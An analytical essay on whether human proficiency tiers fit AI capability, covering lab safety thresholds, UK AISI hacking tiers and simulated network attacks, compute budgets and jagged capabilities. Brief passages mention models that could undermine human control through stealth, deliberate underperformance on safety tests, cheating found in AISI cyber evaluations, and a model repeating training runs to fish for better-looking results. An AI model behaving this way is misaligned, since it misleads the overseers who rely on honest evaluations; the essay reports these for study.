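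Google's cyber threshold refers to the expected harm from high-impact attacks but does not specify who would carry them out. Its threshold for harmful manipulation, which it labels exploratory, applies to a model that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Google does not compare such a model with a human persuader, such as a skilled salesman or propagandist.

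Human tiers fit worst where the worry is that the model itself will misbehave. Google has a threshold for models with enough situational awareness and stealth that Google can't rule out their seriously undermining human control. No profession trains people from novice to expert at this. Anthropic's equivalent covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, so it depends partly on how a model is used. The same model could be below the threshold in a chat window and above it inside a company's training system, whereas a diplomat's level in Arabic stays the same from one posting to the next.

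OpenAI sets no levels for some capabilities of this sort. It sets thresholds only in areas that meet five criteria, one of which is that OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for severe harm. Capabilities that don't meet all five go into "Research Categories". These include the ability to survive and replicate without human help, and the ability to underperform deliberately on safety tests.

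### How the companies changed their levels

OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework was more like a proficiency scale, with four risk levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in the AGORA catalogue of AI policy documents, the framework dates from 18 December 2023 and limited deployment and development according to the level of risk. Version 2 kept only High and Critical.

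*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, concludes that the Low and Medium levels were worth keeping because they helped people think about how capable different models were, on a scale from no danger to critical. It also sets out the case for dropping them, which is that every model was at least Low, any decent new model would be at least Medium, and everybody agreed that Medium models could be released.

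Both points seem right. Low and Medium were of little use for triggering decisions, since not much happened when a model reached them, but they were somewhat useful for describing a model. Without them, "below High" covers everything from a very weak model to one that might reach High next month, as if the State Department reported only whether a diplomat had reached level 3.

Anthropic's numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs) at first applied both to models and to the safeguards around them. In October 2024 Anthropic redefined an ASL as a set of safeguards and used separate capability thresholds to determine when a model needed them. It wanted to match safeguards to particular capabilities instead of to broad categories of model. In the same revision it stopped relying on tests chosen in advance, which it thought might miss new risks or lead to too much caution, and required a positive case that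 a model was far enough from each threshold.

In March 2025 Anthropic also dropped its commitment to define the tests for each ASL before it had models at that level, saying that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". For example, a model might automate a good deal of AI research but give little help with weapons. A single ASL for that model would be too low for its research ability or too high for its ability to help with weapons, so the developer would apply safeguards that were too weak in one area or needlessly strict in the other.

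The February 2026 rewrite went further. Anthropic now thinks it "overly rigid" to list the controls that future capabilities will need. Instead, it asks developers to make a strong argument that the risk is low, and specifies whom the argument has to cover, from individual users to teams backed by powerful states. The ASLs remain as names for the safeguards on existing models, so Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its "ASL-3 protections". It concedes that, under the new approach, developers may have very different ideas of a good argument. Apart from concerns about measurement, Anthropic also rewrote the policy because it no longer wanted to promise to keep risk acceptably low regardless of what its competitors did.

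Version 3.1 of Google's Frontier Safety Framework added a lower set of thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for significant risks that may appear before a model reaches one of Google's Critical Capability Levels. There are two so far, one for weapons and one for stealth and awareness. Google assesses the remaining risk at both kinds of level, but only a critical level also calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is safe enough. Google labels every critical level "level 1" and has not defined a level 2.

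OpenAI's approach is changing again. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the framework. The next month, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing certain frontier training runs. OpenAI would like these documents to become full safety cases, but acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

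OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) arranges safeguards by the stage a model has reached: containment during research, close monitoring when staff use it, and protection against misuse once the public can use it. A model's stage is much easier to establish than its capability level because the company decides when to release it. But a model can be dangerous even during research, so the company still has to find out what it can do.

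### Ladders and tripwires

In a ladder, each level includes the ones below it, as ILR level 3 includes level 2. A tripwire is a single point that triggers a response when something crosses it. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes an arrangement that needs only tripwires, in which developers set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific safeguards at each one, and prepare to pause if the safeguards aren't ready.

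| | ILR scale | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of levels | Six, with five plus levels between | Four thresholds, unnumbered | Two in each of three areas | One to three in each of four areas |
| Descriptions of lower levels | Yes, down to no proficiency | No | None below High | Tracked levels in two areas |
| Does a higher level imply the lower? | Yes, by rule | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated, but likely for weapons |
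| Alternatives joined by "or" | At some plus levels, such as 2+ | In automated research | In four of six thresholds | No |
| What a level triggers | Nothing by itself; employers set requirements | Company safeguards, and a recommended standard of argument for the industry | High: safeguards that vary by area. Critical: a halt until adequate safeguards exist | Risk assessment and safeguards, plus a safety case at critical levels |

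A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in biology if it can help an expert develop a dangerous new agent, or if it can carry out the full process of making a regulated or new biological threat once connected to laboratory equipment. Models at this level may therefore have only one of these capabilities or both, whereas speakers at ILR level 3 have a lot in common because each must meet the whole description. The two capabilities call for different precautions. A developer might vet expert users to address the first and restrict access to equipment to address the second.

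Letting either of two capabilities meet a threshold is sensible for a warning, but readers can't tell from the level alone which capability a model has. When OpenAI could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical cybersecurity threshold, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gave both alternatives for that threshold. When OpenAI later placed Astra at that level, the company's *Path to Astra* explained the decision in terms that match the first alternative, finding and exploiting unknown flaws.

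Higher levels don't reliably include lower ones either. A specialised design tool might help an expert invent a new pathogen but be useless to a novice, and so reach Critical in biology without meeting the description of High. Google calls its approach to research and misalignment "tiered", but the lower level concerns stealth and the upper ones concern AI research, and a model could in principle speed up research enormously without being stealthy. Of the two research levels, one requires that people have already used the model to accelerate progress, while the other requires only that the model could automate the work. A powerful enough model would therefore reach only the automation level on the day it was finished.

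The thresholds can still trigger the right response. A model at Critical but not High would be subject to OpenAI's stricter rule, which is to halt further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. The policy didn't describe those safeguards, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another commentary, pointed out. But unlike an ILR level, a threshold gives a reader little information about what else the model can do.

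Safeguards build on one another more than capabilities do. Google recommends security levels 2+, 3 and 4, based on a scale from the research institute RAND, and each level can add to the measures of the one before. Anthropic's protections against novel weapons must be at least as strong as its ASL-3 protections and cover more kinds of use. Safeguards can accumulate this way because a company chooses the order in which it adds them. Even so, a model that reaches a threshold doesn't always get stronger safeguards. Google may accept less security than it recommends if, for example, other developers protect similar models no better.

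More recently, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want developers to agree on these limits and to have safeguards in place before each step up, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Enforcing such a rule would require a graded scale for measuring how far a model is above people, and the current thresholds were not designed for that.

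## The view that human tiers carry over to AI

Some people think the scale employers have used for centuries to rank workers by skill is good enough for comparing models with people. People who hold this view would call a model an apprentice if it does the work of an apprentice, and would start to worry when it does the work of an expert.

One argument for this view is that officials understand human tiers. A minister with ten minutes to decide whether hospitals need better computer security will learn much more from hearing that a model can do work that usually takes ten years' experience than from hearing that it scored 0.41 on a benchmark. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, designed its scales of AI capability so that people outside the field could follow AI's progress.

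Human tiers also indicate who could do the work without AI. Many people have a year or two of experience in computer security. Far fewer have ten, and most of those have good jobs and no wish to carry out attacks. If an attack needs a veteran, the shortage of malicious veterans protects people, and a model that can do a veteran's work removes that protection. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes such a shift. Even with eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025, novices in RAND's research found the harder hacking puzzles very difficult, but people with no security expertise can now solve all of them with AI agents.

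The best evidence for this view is that models have, on average, climbed the tiers in order. The labels would make little sense if models had mastered expert work while still failing at most apprentice work. METR (2026) adds that measuring models against human abilities helps us generalise to entirely new tasks, which is a main purpose of levels.

### How a hacking task gets its tier

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, has kept the most useful record of this climb. It sorts its hacking tasks into four tiers. The glossary of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) defines each tier by who could do the tasks in it. The last column of the table comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), which used 70 of the 96 tasks.

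| Tier | Who could do the task | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Someone with technical skills but little or no security knowledge, such as a data analyst | 18 |
| Apprentice | Someone with 1–3 years' professional experience in security, or a less skilled hacker for hire | 25 |
| Practitioner | Someone with 3–10 years' experience, or a specialist such as a ransomware developer | 19 |
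| Expert | A veteran with at least 10 years' experience and deep knowledge of several areas | 8 |

Most of these tasks are capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a hidden string of text. A computer can mark them by checking whether the solver found the string.

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) explained how they assigned tiers to tasks in their tests of OpenAI's o1 model. Whoever wrote or adapted a task proposed a rating, and a UK AISI researcher then adjusted the ratings to make them consistent. The full scale runs from 0, for no skill at all, to 6, for a well-resourced nation state, and the four tiers are levels 1 to 4. Each task got a separate rating for each skill it needed. For example, a task that involved breaking out of a restricted part of a system got a 2 for exploiting weaknesses and a 1 for network operations.

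These ratings are experts' opinions about who could solve a task. Reviewers could also see how contestants had done in a public competition for only 15 of the 47 tasks. The institutes warn that the tasks may not resemble the real work of the people in the labels. The definitions are also slightly inconsistent. The Trends Report's summary gives an apprentice less than one year's experience, while its glossary gives one to three. Rating tasks by expert opinion is what the Council of Europe calls an intuitive method. The ILR scale was produced the same way, but its examiners have had seventy years to agree on what its levels mean.

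AISI applies the tiers to tasks and reports how often a model solves the tasks in each tier. Concluding from these results that the model "is an expert" requires a further inference.

### The climb since 2023

According to AISI, the best models solved fewer than 9% of apprentice tasks in late 2023, just over 10% in early 2024 and 50% in 2025. No model could solve any expert task until April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's model succeeded on expert tasks 73% of the time.

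The 10%, 50% and 73% figures don't form a single trend, because the last comes from a different tier and a more generous test. In its April results, AISI let models use up to 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) on each apprentice task and up to 50 million on each expert task. There are also so few expert tasks that one can change the score considerably. If a test has eight, a model that masters one more gains 12.5 percentage points. The size of the jump is therefore uncertain, though the order in which models reached the tiers is fairly clear.

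The American half of the o1 test provides a check that doesn't depend on how anyone defines an apprentice. US AISI and UK AISI report results for 40 competition puzzles, along with the time the fastest human team took to solve each one. Five models made ten attempts at every puzzle. All five solved each of the six puzzles that took people 7 minutes or less, and none solved any of the 16 that took more than 75 minutes. Between those times, model success tracked human solve time much less closely. No model solved one puzzle that took people 29 minutes, but three solved one that took 75.

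Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, has found a similar pattern in its own tasks, which it sorts by difficulty level. Its *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* describes success rates that typically start high and fall as the level rises. The tiers also seem consistent across models from different developers. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in all four tiers.

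Results on individual tasks are less consistent. The o1 model solved several apprentice tasks but failed one non-expert task in all ten attempts, while two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet each solved it once. Newer models still do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026). Supporters of human tiers can reasonably reply that people have gaps too. The gaps also matter less if models' abilities are connected by a strong general factor (a single statistical variable behind much of the variation in scores). But the averages mainly show that the tiers rank tasks sensibly, and are much weaker evidence that a model which passes the expert tasks can do the rest of an expert's job.

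The tiers are also becoming less useful for measuring the most capable models. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that Mythos Preview had solved all six of the longest tasks, which would take a human expert eight hours or more, on every attempt, even with the lower token limit. The scale has two levels above expert, for nation states, but in 2024 the institute had no tasks at those levels because it is hard to build an automatic test of what a government can do with a large team and a large budget. Evidence is similarly scarce at the top of the ILR scale. METR expects many human benchmarks to stop being useful as models get very good.

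### Whether the skills add up to an attack

AISI accepts that even its expert puzzles test specific skills in isolation, whereas a real attack on a network involves dozens of linked steps across many machines and can take human experts weeks. So a model might pass the expert tier without being able to carry out the kind of attack that makes human experts dangerous.

To find out, AISI built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours.

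| Range | Model | Reported | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
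| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | Every completed run |

The result for Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, comes from TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The Zero Energy results come from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

The Last Ones is an easy target in some ways. The attacker starts with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms, which a human expert would try hard to avoid. Zero Energy has stronger security, and its designers didn't plant a way in. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra still solved it in just over five hours without human help, and that the speed of progress surprised the institute. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards,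 so the results show the models' capabilities rather than what a member of the public could get them to do.

I think this is a good result for human tiers, since models that could solve expert puzzles turned out, within months, to be able to carry out whole attacks. But the puzzles did not predict which models could do so. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5 on the puzzles, yet it got less far on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the leading models for hacking. AISI puts less weight on comparisons from its ranges because it has only a few of them. Even so, evaluators have to test a model on a network to know whether it can attack one.

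A model can also pass without using the skill in the label. In July 2026, AISI announced that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### How the computing budget changes the level

A model can solve harder tasks with more computing power, so its level depends partly on how much the tester is willing to pay for. AISI measures this with a time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model has an 80% chance of completing. AISI's approximate figures for hacking tasks in mid-2026 are below.

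| Limit per task | One recent model | Best models |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million tokens | 40 minutes | 2 hours |
| 50 million tokens | 4 hours | 14 hours |

The 14 hours is presumably an extrapolation, since the longest task in the institute's set in May took 12 hours, but the effect is too large for that to explain. No model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a tester who set a limit of 10 million would have concluded that no model could finish it.

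AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) found that each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. As an example of the danger, it describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That 25-fold increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. If a safety policy set its threshold at 20%, this model would cross it at around 14 million tokens. Two testers could therefore disagree about whether the model was dangerous only because one stopped at 10 million tokens and the other at 20 million.

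One reply is that human exams also have fixed conditions. The US military's listening test plays each passage at most twice, and people still treat its levels as meaningful. Testers could report the token budget along with the tier, for example by saying that a model solves most practitioner tasks with 2.5 million tokens.

This would help, and AISI recommends going further and reporting the whole curve. But a diplomat who speaks Arabic at level 2 won't reach level 3 if the exam runs five hours longer, whereas a model's result can change that much with a higher limit. Attackers also don't have to keep to the tester's limit. At 50 million tokens, an attempt cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. AISI keeps the lower limit for its time horizons to compare models over time, and because the newest models succeed so often without a limit that it can't calculate a horizon.

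Rankings are more stable than levels. When AISI raised the token limit to 50 million and used its full set of tasks, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models. Extra computing power also helps less in some fields. On HealthBench, a set of healthcare tasks, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. Gains seem largest in work such as hacking and programming, where a model can check whether its last attempt worked and try again.

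### Scales for AI in general

The cyber tiers cover one profession, but people have also tried to grade AI as a whole. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale from "emerging" through "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" to "superhuman". A competent system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, and an expert one at least as well as the 90th percentile. This defines "expert" numerically, which most professions never do. But the percentile depends on which adults count as skilled, whereas a speaker's ILR level doesn't depend on how other people perform.

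The OECD published a beta version of its AI Capability Indicators in 2025. The indicators consist of nine scales, covering abilities from language and creativity to handling objects, and each scale has five levels. Level 1 covers tasks that AI solved long ago, and a system at level 5 can reproduce every aspect of the human ability.

Small groups of academics wrote the scales. Yvette Graham, Arthur Graesser and Swen Ribeiro wrote the one for language. They chose six dimensions: meaning, the forms of communication a system handles, the number of languages, knowledge, reasoning and learning. They then reviewed benchmarks for about half of the roughly 40 task types into which researchers divide the field, and matched typical tasks to levels. This table condenses the OECD's descriptions.

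| Level | Meaning | Forms and languages | Knowledge and reasoning | Learning | Typical task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Matches keywords | Text in one language | None | Only rules that people write | Keyword search |
| 2 | Produces grammatical language | Two forms, in the best-resourced languages | One body of text; basic problem solving | Needs retraining, perhaps with a new design | Parsing sentences |
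| 3 | Reliably gets meanings right | Most forms, a variety of languages | Several bodies of text; some logic and social reasoning | Fine-tuning after training | Scoring essays |
| 4 | Interprets context appropriately | All forms, and many languages, including some with little data | The whole web; analysis of complex subjects | Continuous, with no major redesign between versions | Dialogue |
| 5 | Captures style, tone and humour | Any language, learned on the fly from little data | Up-to-date knowledge of the world; critical thinking | Lifelong, without separate periods of training | Describing videos |

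A system reaches a level if it reliably shows most of the abilities in the description. This is more lenient than the ILR's sustained-performance rule, which requires all of them. The experts put the large language models of November 2024 at level 3 for language, although the models made things up, reasoned poorly and couldn't learn as they went.

All nine ratings were 2 or 3, which the OECD calls "an indirect consequence of our approach to constructing the inaugural scales". It built the scales from the main steps in AI's development, with the steps already taken at the bottom and the remaining ones at the top, so AI ended up in the middle. A 3 out of 5 therefore doesn't mean that AI is about halfway to human ability. The OECD also expects many researchers to disagree with the ratings.

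The scales support human tiers less than they appear to, because only the top level describes a person. Children can hold conversations years before they can mark essays, but the language scale puts essay scoring at level 3 and dialogue at level 4. The lower levels evidently follow the order in which AI developed these abilities rather than the order in which people learn them.

Even on scales made for AI, systems at the same level can have little in common. The OECD puts both GPT-4o and Sony's robot dog AIBO at level 2 on its social interaction scale. GPT-4o has a strong social memory but no body and no sense of identity. AIBO has a body and a basic identity but is much worse at solving social problems.

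## The view that human tiers mislead about AI

A tier saves people a lot of testing. A hospital hiring a kidney transplant surgeon doesn't check whether she can stitch a wound, because surgeons learn to stitch long before they do transplants. People who think human tiers mislead about AI can accept that models have, on average, climbed the UK institute's cyber tiers in order. But they object that a model may have learned to do harder tasks without learning the easier ones that people learn first. We could then infer little from its tier beyond which tasks it has passed.

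Employers mostly reason downwards, from a hard task that someone passed to easier ones that nobody tested. Safety testers would also like to reason upwards, from a model's failure on apprentice tasks to the conclusion that it can't do an expert's work, so that they can skip the expensive expert tests. With people, both inferences are fairly safe, because tasks come in roughly the same order of difficulty for everyone. If the order is different for machines, reasoning downwards can make a model look more useful than it is, and reasoning upwards can make it look safer than it is.

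### Machine translation on the ILR scale

Researchers can test this objection by giving machines tasks whose order of difficulty for people is well established. In the 2000s, American researchers did this for machine translation using the ILR scale, partly because government officials wanted to judge the technology in the terms they already used for human translators.

In the 2004 pilot by Clifford and colleagues, only the Spanish output was good enough to show the expected decline, and even that decline is hard to interpret. The scoring software counted the words and phrases that a translation shared with several human translations. When the researchers scored the human translators against one another the same way, those scores also generally fell as the level rose. There are few good ways to translate a car advertisement but many to translate an essay, so two excellent translations of an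 essay may share few phrases. In principle, the Spanish system could have translated equally well at every level and still scored worse at the highest level.

*Direct Application of A Language Learner Test To MT Evaluation* (Reeder, 2006) graded machine translation systems with a test meant for language learners. Three systems each translated one French text at every level from 0 to 4, and language professionals marked the English as they would mark a trainee's. They deducted 4 points for a grammatical error that changed the meaning, 2 for a wrong or untranslated word, 1 for awkward phrasing and half a point for a slip. The score is the number of words minus the deductions, divided by the number of words. A 100-word passage with ten untranslated words would score 0.80, and a trainee needs more than 0.90 to pass.

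| Level of text | Mainly word-for-word system | Grammar-based system | Most sophisticated system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

All three systems did worst on the easiest text and best at level 2, but none passed at any level. If the pass mark had been 0.70, the two better systems would have passed only level 2, and an examiner following the sustained-performance rule would have rated them below level 0. It would be very strange to meet a person like this, who translated the French for "What's your name?" as "How do you appellez yourselves?" but could make a fair attempt at a news report.

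Reeder attributes the result to the systems' limited dictionaries and intended use. The level 0 text consisted of very simple phrases, such as newspaper headings. Only 16% of its words were common grammatical words such as "the" and "of", against 43% to 56% at the other levels, so the dictionaries covered it poorly. Developers had also designed such systems for news and technical writing, which is closest to level 2, so the order of difficulty for the machine followed its intended use. With only one text per level, though, a different set of headings might have produced a different result.

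*ILR-Based MT Comprehension Test with Multi-Level Questions* (Jones, Herzog and colleagues, 2007) used more material and tested whether people could understand machine translations. The test used 24 Arabic documents from newswires, online discussion groups, broadcast news and talk radio. Each of 49 readers saw every document in English, translated either by a professional or by a machine. Two testing experts had written the questions without seeing any machine output.

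| Level of question | Correct on human translation | Correct on machine translation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | 97% | 77% | 20 points |
| 2 | 96% | 82% | 14 points |
| 2+ | 91% | 76% | 15 points |
| 3 | 88% | 51% | 37 points |

With human translations, readers' scores fell steadily as the questions got harder, but with machine translations, readers did better at level 2 than below it. The last column best shows how much machine translation lowered scores, because it removes the difficulty readers would have had anyway. By that measure, machine translation lowered scores by far the most at level 3, but it lowered them more on the simplest questions than on those at level 2 or 2+.

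The dip at the bottom is weak evidence, because the test contained no true level 1 documents. Its simplest questions were about details, such as the names of people and places, in level 2 or 3 documents. Across the test, readers answered 71% of questions about personal names correctly and 83% of the others. The dip may therefore reflect the software mangling names rather than doing poorly on easy texts. The drop at level 3 is also hard to attribute to the level of the texts, because most documents at that level came from talk radio, where the system had to process recorded speech and scores were the lowest of any genre.

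The readers also made up for some of the machine's errors. The machine badly garbled instructions for a foot massage, yet every reader worked out that you should start with oil. The results therefore reflect the readers' common sense as well as the machine's ability, and probably overstate that ability.

At the usual pass mark of 70%, readers passed everything except level 3, as ordinary linguists at level 2+ would. *New Measures of Effectiveness for Human Language Technology* (Jones, Shen and colleagues, 2005) describes an earlier Arabic test with a similar result, in which readers of machine output generally passed levels 1 and 2 and failed level 3. The human order of levels was good enough for a coarse pass or fail, but it hid a weakness on simple material that nobody would expect in a person.

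The order has held up reasonably well with newer systems. In *COMPLEXITYMT*, Imperial, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, including GPT-5.4 and Google's commercial translator, on texts with established CEFR levels. They scored the translations with software that doesn't compare them with human ones, which avoids the problem in the 2004 pilot. Quality generally fell as the level rose. On one of the two quality measures, the correlation between level and quality was about −0.47 for English documents, −0.34 for French and −0.13 for Dutch, where −1 would mean a higher level always brought a worse translation.

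That relationship is real but loose. There is also little evidence about the bottom of the scale, where the older systems went wrong, because only 3 of the 115 English documents were at A1. Russian sentences were an exception, since their translations improved on one of the two measures as the level rose. The researchers suggest this is because most systems trained on more advanced Russian texts, which use conventional written language. If so, the explanation resembles Reeder's, that what a machine does well depends on what its developers gave it.

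### The jagged frontier

The phrase "jagged frontier" comes from an experiment that Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran with management consultants in 2023. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recounts that AI greatly improved the consultants' work on some realistic tasks but made it worse on others that looked similar. This is a problem for anyone who relies on tiers, because they can't safely predict from a model's success on one task how it will do on the next.

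In 2024, Lexin Zhou and colleagues looked for a level of difficulty low enough that models stopped making mistakes. They tested several families of models on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions. The models did better on questions that people found easier, which supports the use of human tiers. But the models still made mistakes on the easiest questions, and the larger ones had improved mainly on the harder questions.

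Both studies used models that are now obsolete, and lists of things that AI can't do go out of date quickly. Machine Heart's *Why GPT‑5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 Score Below 1%* reported that people could solve every environment in ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public set. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), its score rose to 38.3% after testers changed the software around the model. The official version had been deleting the model's private reasoning after every move, so part of the gap between people and the model came from the test.

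AI capabilities have stayed uneven even as particular failures have been fixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still calls them "jagged", because models do very well on difficult benchmarks and fail some basic tasks. In a test built around a card game, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave models all the advice an experienced player could think of. The models achieved only 2 to 3.5 more of the game's 21 objectives than they did without the advice, and stayed well below an expert. The gap is even wider outside software. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites Stanford's finding that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, most of which a teenager could presumably do.

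The most direct comparison of what people and models find hard comes from psychology. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) adapted three tests that clinicians and psychologists use on people: completing a pattern, finding tokens hidden in boxes without searching the same box twice, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. They gave the tests to ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, in both words and pictures.

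On the pattern test, people got 81% right when the patterns were pictures and 43% when they were strings of symbols. Models did better with symbols, where GPT-5 scored 54% on the multiple-choice version and Grok 4 Fast scored 69%. Ranking the two formats by human difficulty would therefore give the wrong order for the models. The comparison is imperfect because the pictures and the symbols were different puzzles, and the human scores on symbols come from only nine people.

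People and models failed the box test for different reasons. People mainly had trouble remembering where they had looked, and they scored about 98% when they had a record of their moves. The models always had such a record, yet several scored near zero on the hard picture version. GPT-5's score on pictures rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a written description that contained no new information. Some models' scores also varied widely between identical runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 over three runs of an easy version, with a standard deviation of 0.38. An ILR examiner could hardly call any level sustained given that much variation.

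*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) suggests one way such gaps can arise, using a toy task whose upper layer depends on a lower layer of simple sums. A network that learned the upper layer learned only part of the lower one. The parts it needed became easier to detect inside the network, while the rest became harder to detect.

Human levels work only if this does not happen. A pupil who masters long division has normally learned to subtract along the way and can then subtract when counting change, but a network might learn only the subtractions that come up in its long divisions. The toy task is far removed from a commercial language model, and the incomplete lower layer explained only some of the network's mistakes. Still, the task shows how a system could acquire an advanced skill without fully acquiring the basic skill beneath it, which is what critics of tiers suspect.

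### Famous theorems and ordinary research

AI in late 2026 has a mix of abilities that would be very odd in a person. AI systems have solved some famous open problems in mathematics, but two leading models could not match a single recent paper on how to train AI.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested this. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each 3,000 hours of GPU time and asked them to invent a better way of improving a model after its main training. The researchers then compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a human-invented method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither AI had seen the paper on that method or had internet access.

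Judged generously, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. The figure fell to 15% after the researchers allowed for how much the method slowed training and left out the gain from reruns. Fable 5's method produced no improvement. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs so that luck would make their methods look better, which Fable 5 described as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which had apparently memorised the paper, did not fully match it either. So the models had trouble both coming up with ideas and carrying them out.

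This comparison is not a fair test of whether the models fall below a human tier, because it included no human competitors. Epoch AI chose one successful paper, and most human researchers with the same budget would probably fail to match it too. The contrast with mathematics is still striking, because many more people have published a useful training method than have solved a famous open problem. If AI found tasks difficult in the same order as people do, a system that can solve such a problem should also be able to develop a useful training method.

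Models did much better on a similar task with a clearer target. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had them try to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The starting recipe took 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 got down to 2,726, closing 82% of the gap. None of the models found a fundamentally new method, and the techniques in the winning recipes resembled published ones. Fable 5 beat Sol on this task but did worse than Sol on Epoch AI's test. Both tasks are AI research, and a manager would probably have given them to the same employee.

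The usual explanation is that models are strongest where a computer can check the answer. Developers improve them by rewarding successful attempts, which is easy with a proof or a program and hard with a choice of research topic. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports METR results that fit this explanation. Models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

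*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies. The researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents did the engineering without help, but the graders rejected the research. Two papers is a small sample, though the graders knew the questions unusually well.

Checkability doesn't fully explain which tasks AI agents do well. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports figures that OpenAI released in November 2026. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a finished model), even though code is among the easiest kinds of work to check. Whether these agents were as good as a mid-career research engineer,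 the standard in OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement, would depend a great deal on which of these tasks OpenAI looked at.

An average score can hide how much performance varies between tasks. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from their own workplace, such as graphic design and planning research, and Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. An employee who did two thirds of every task properly would have the same average as one who did two thirds of the tasks perfectly and botched the rest, but they would be in very different positions.

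### How well human time predicts failure

Supporters of human tiers can reasonably reply that tasks harder for people are still, on average, harder for models. The best evidence comes from METR's measure of task length, the 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, which works like the UK institute's horizons for hacking but requires a 50% chance of success instead of 80%.

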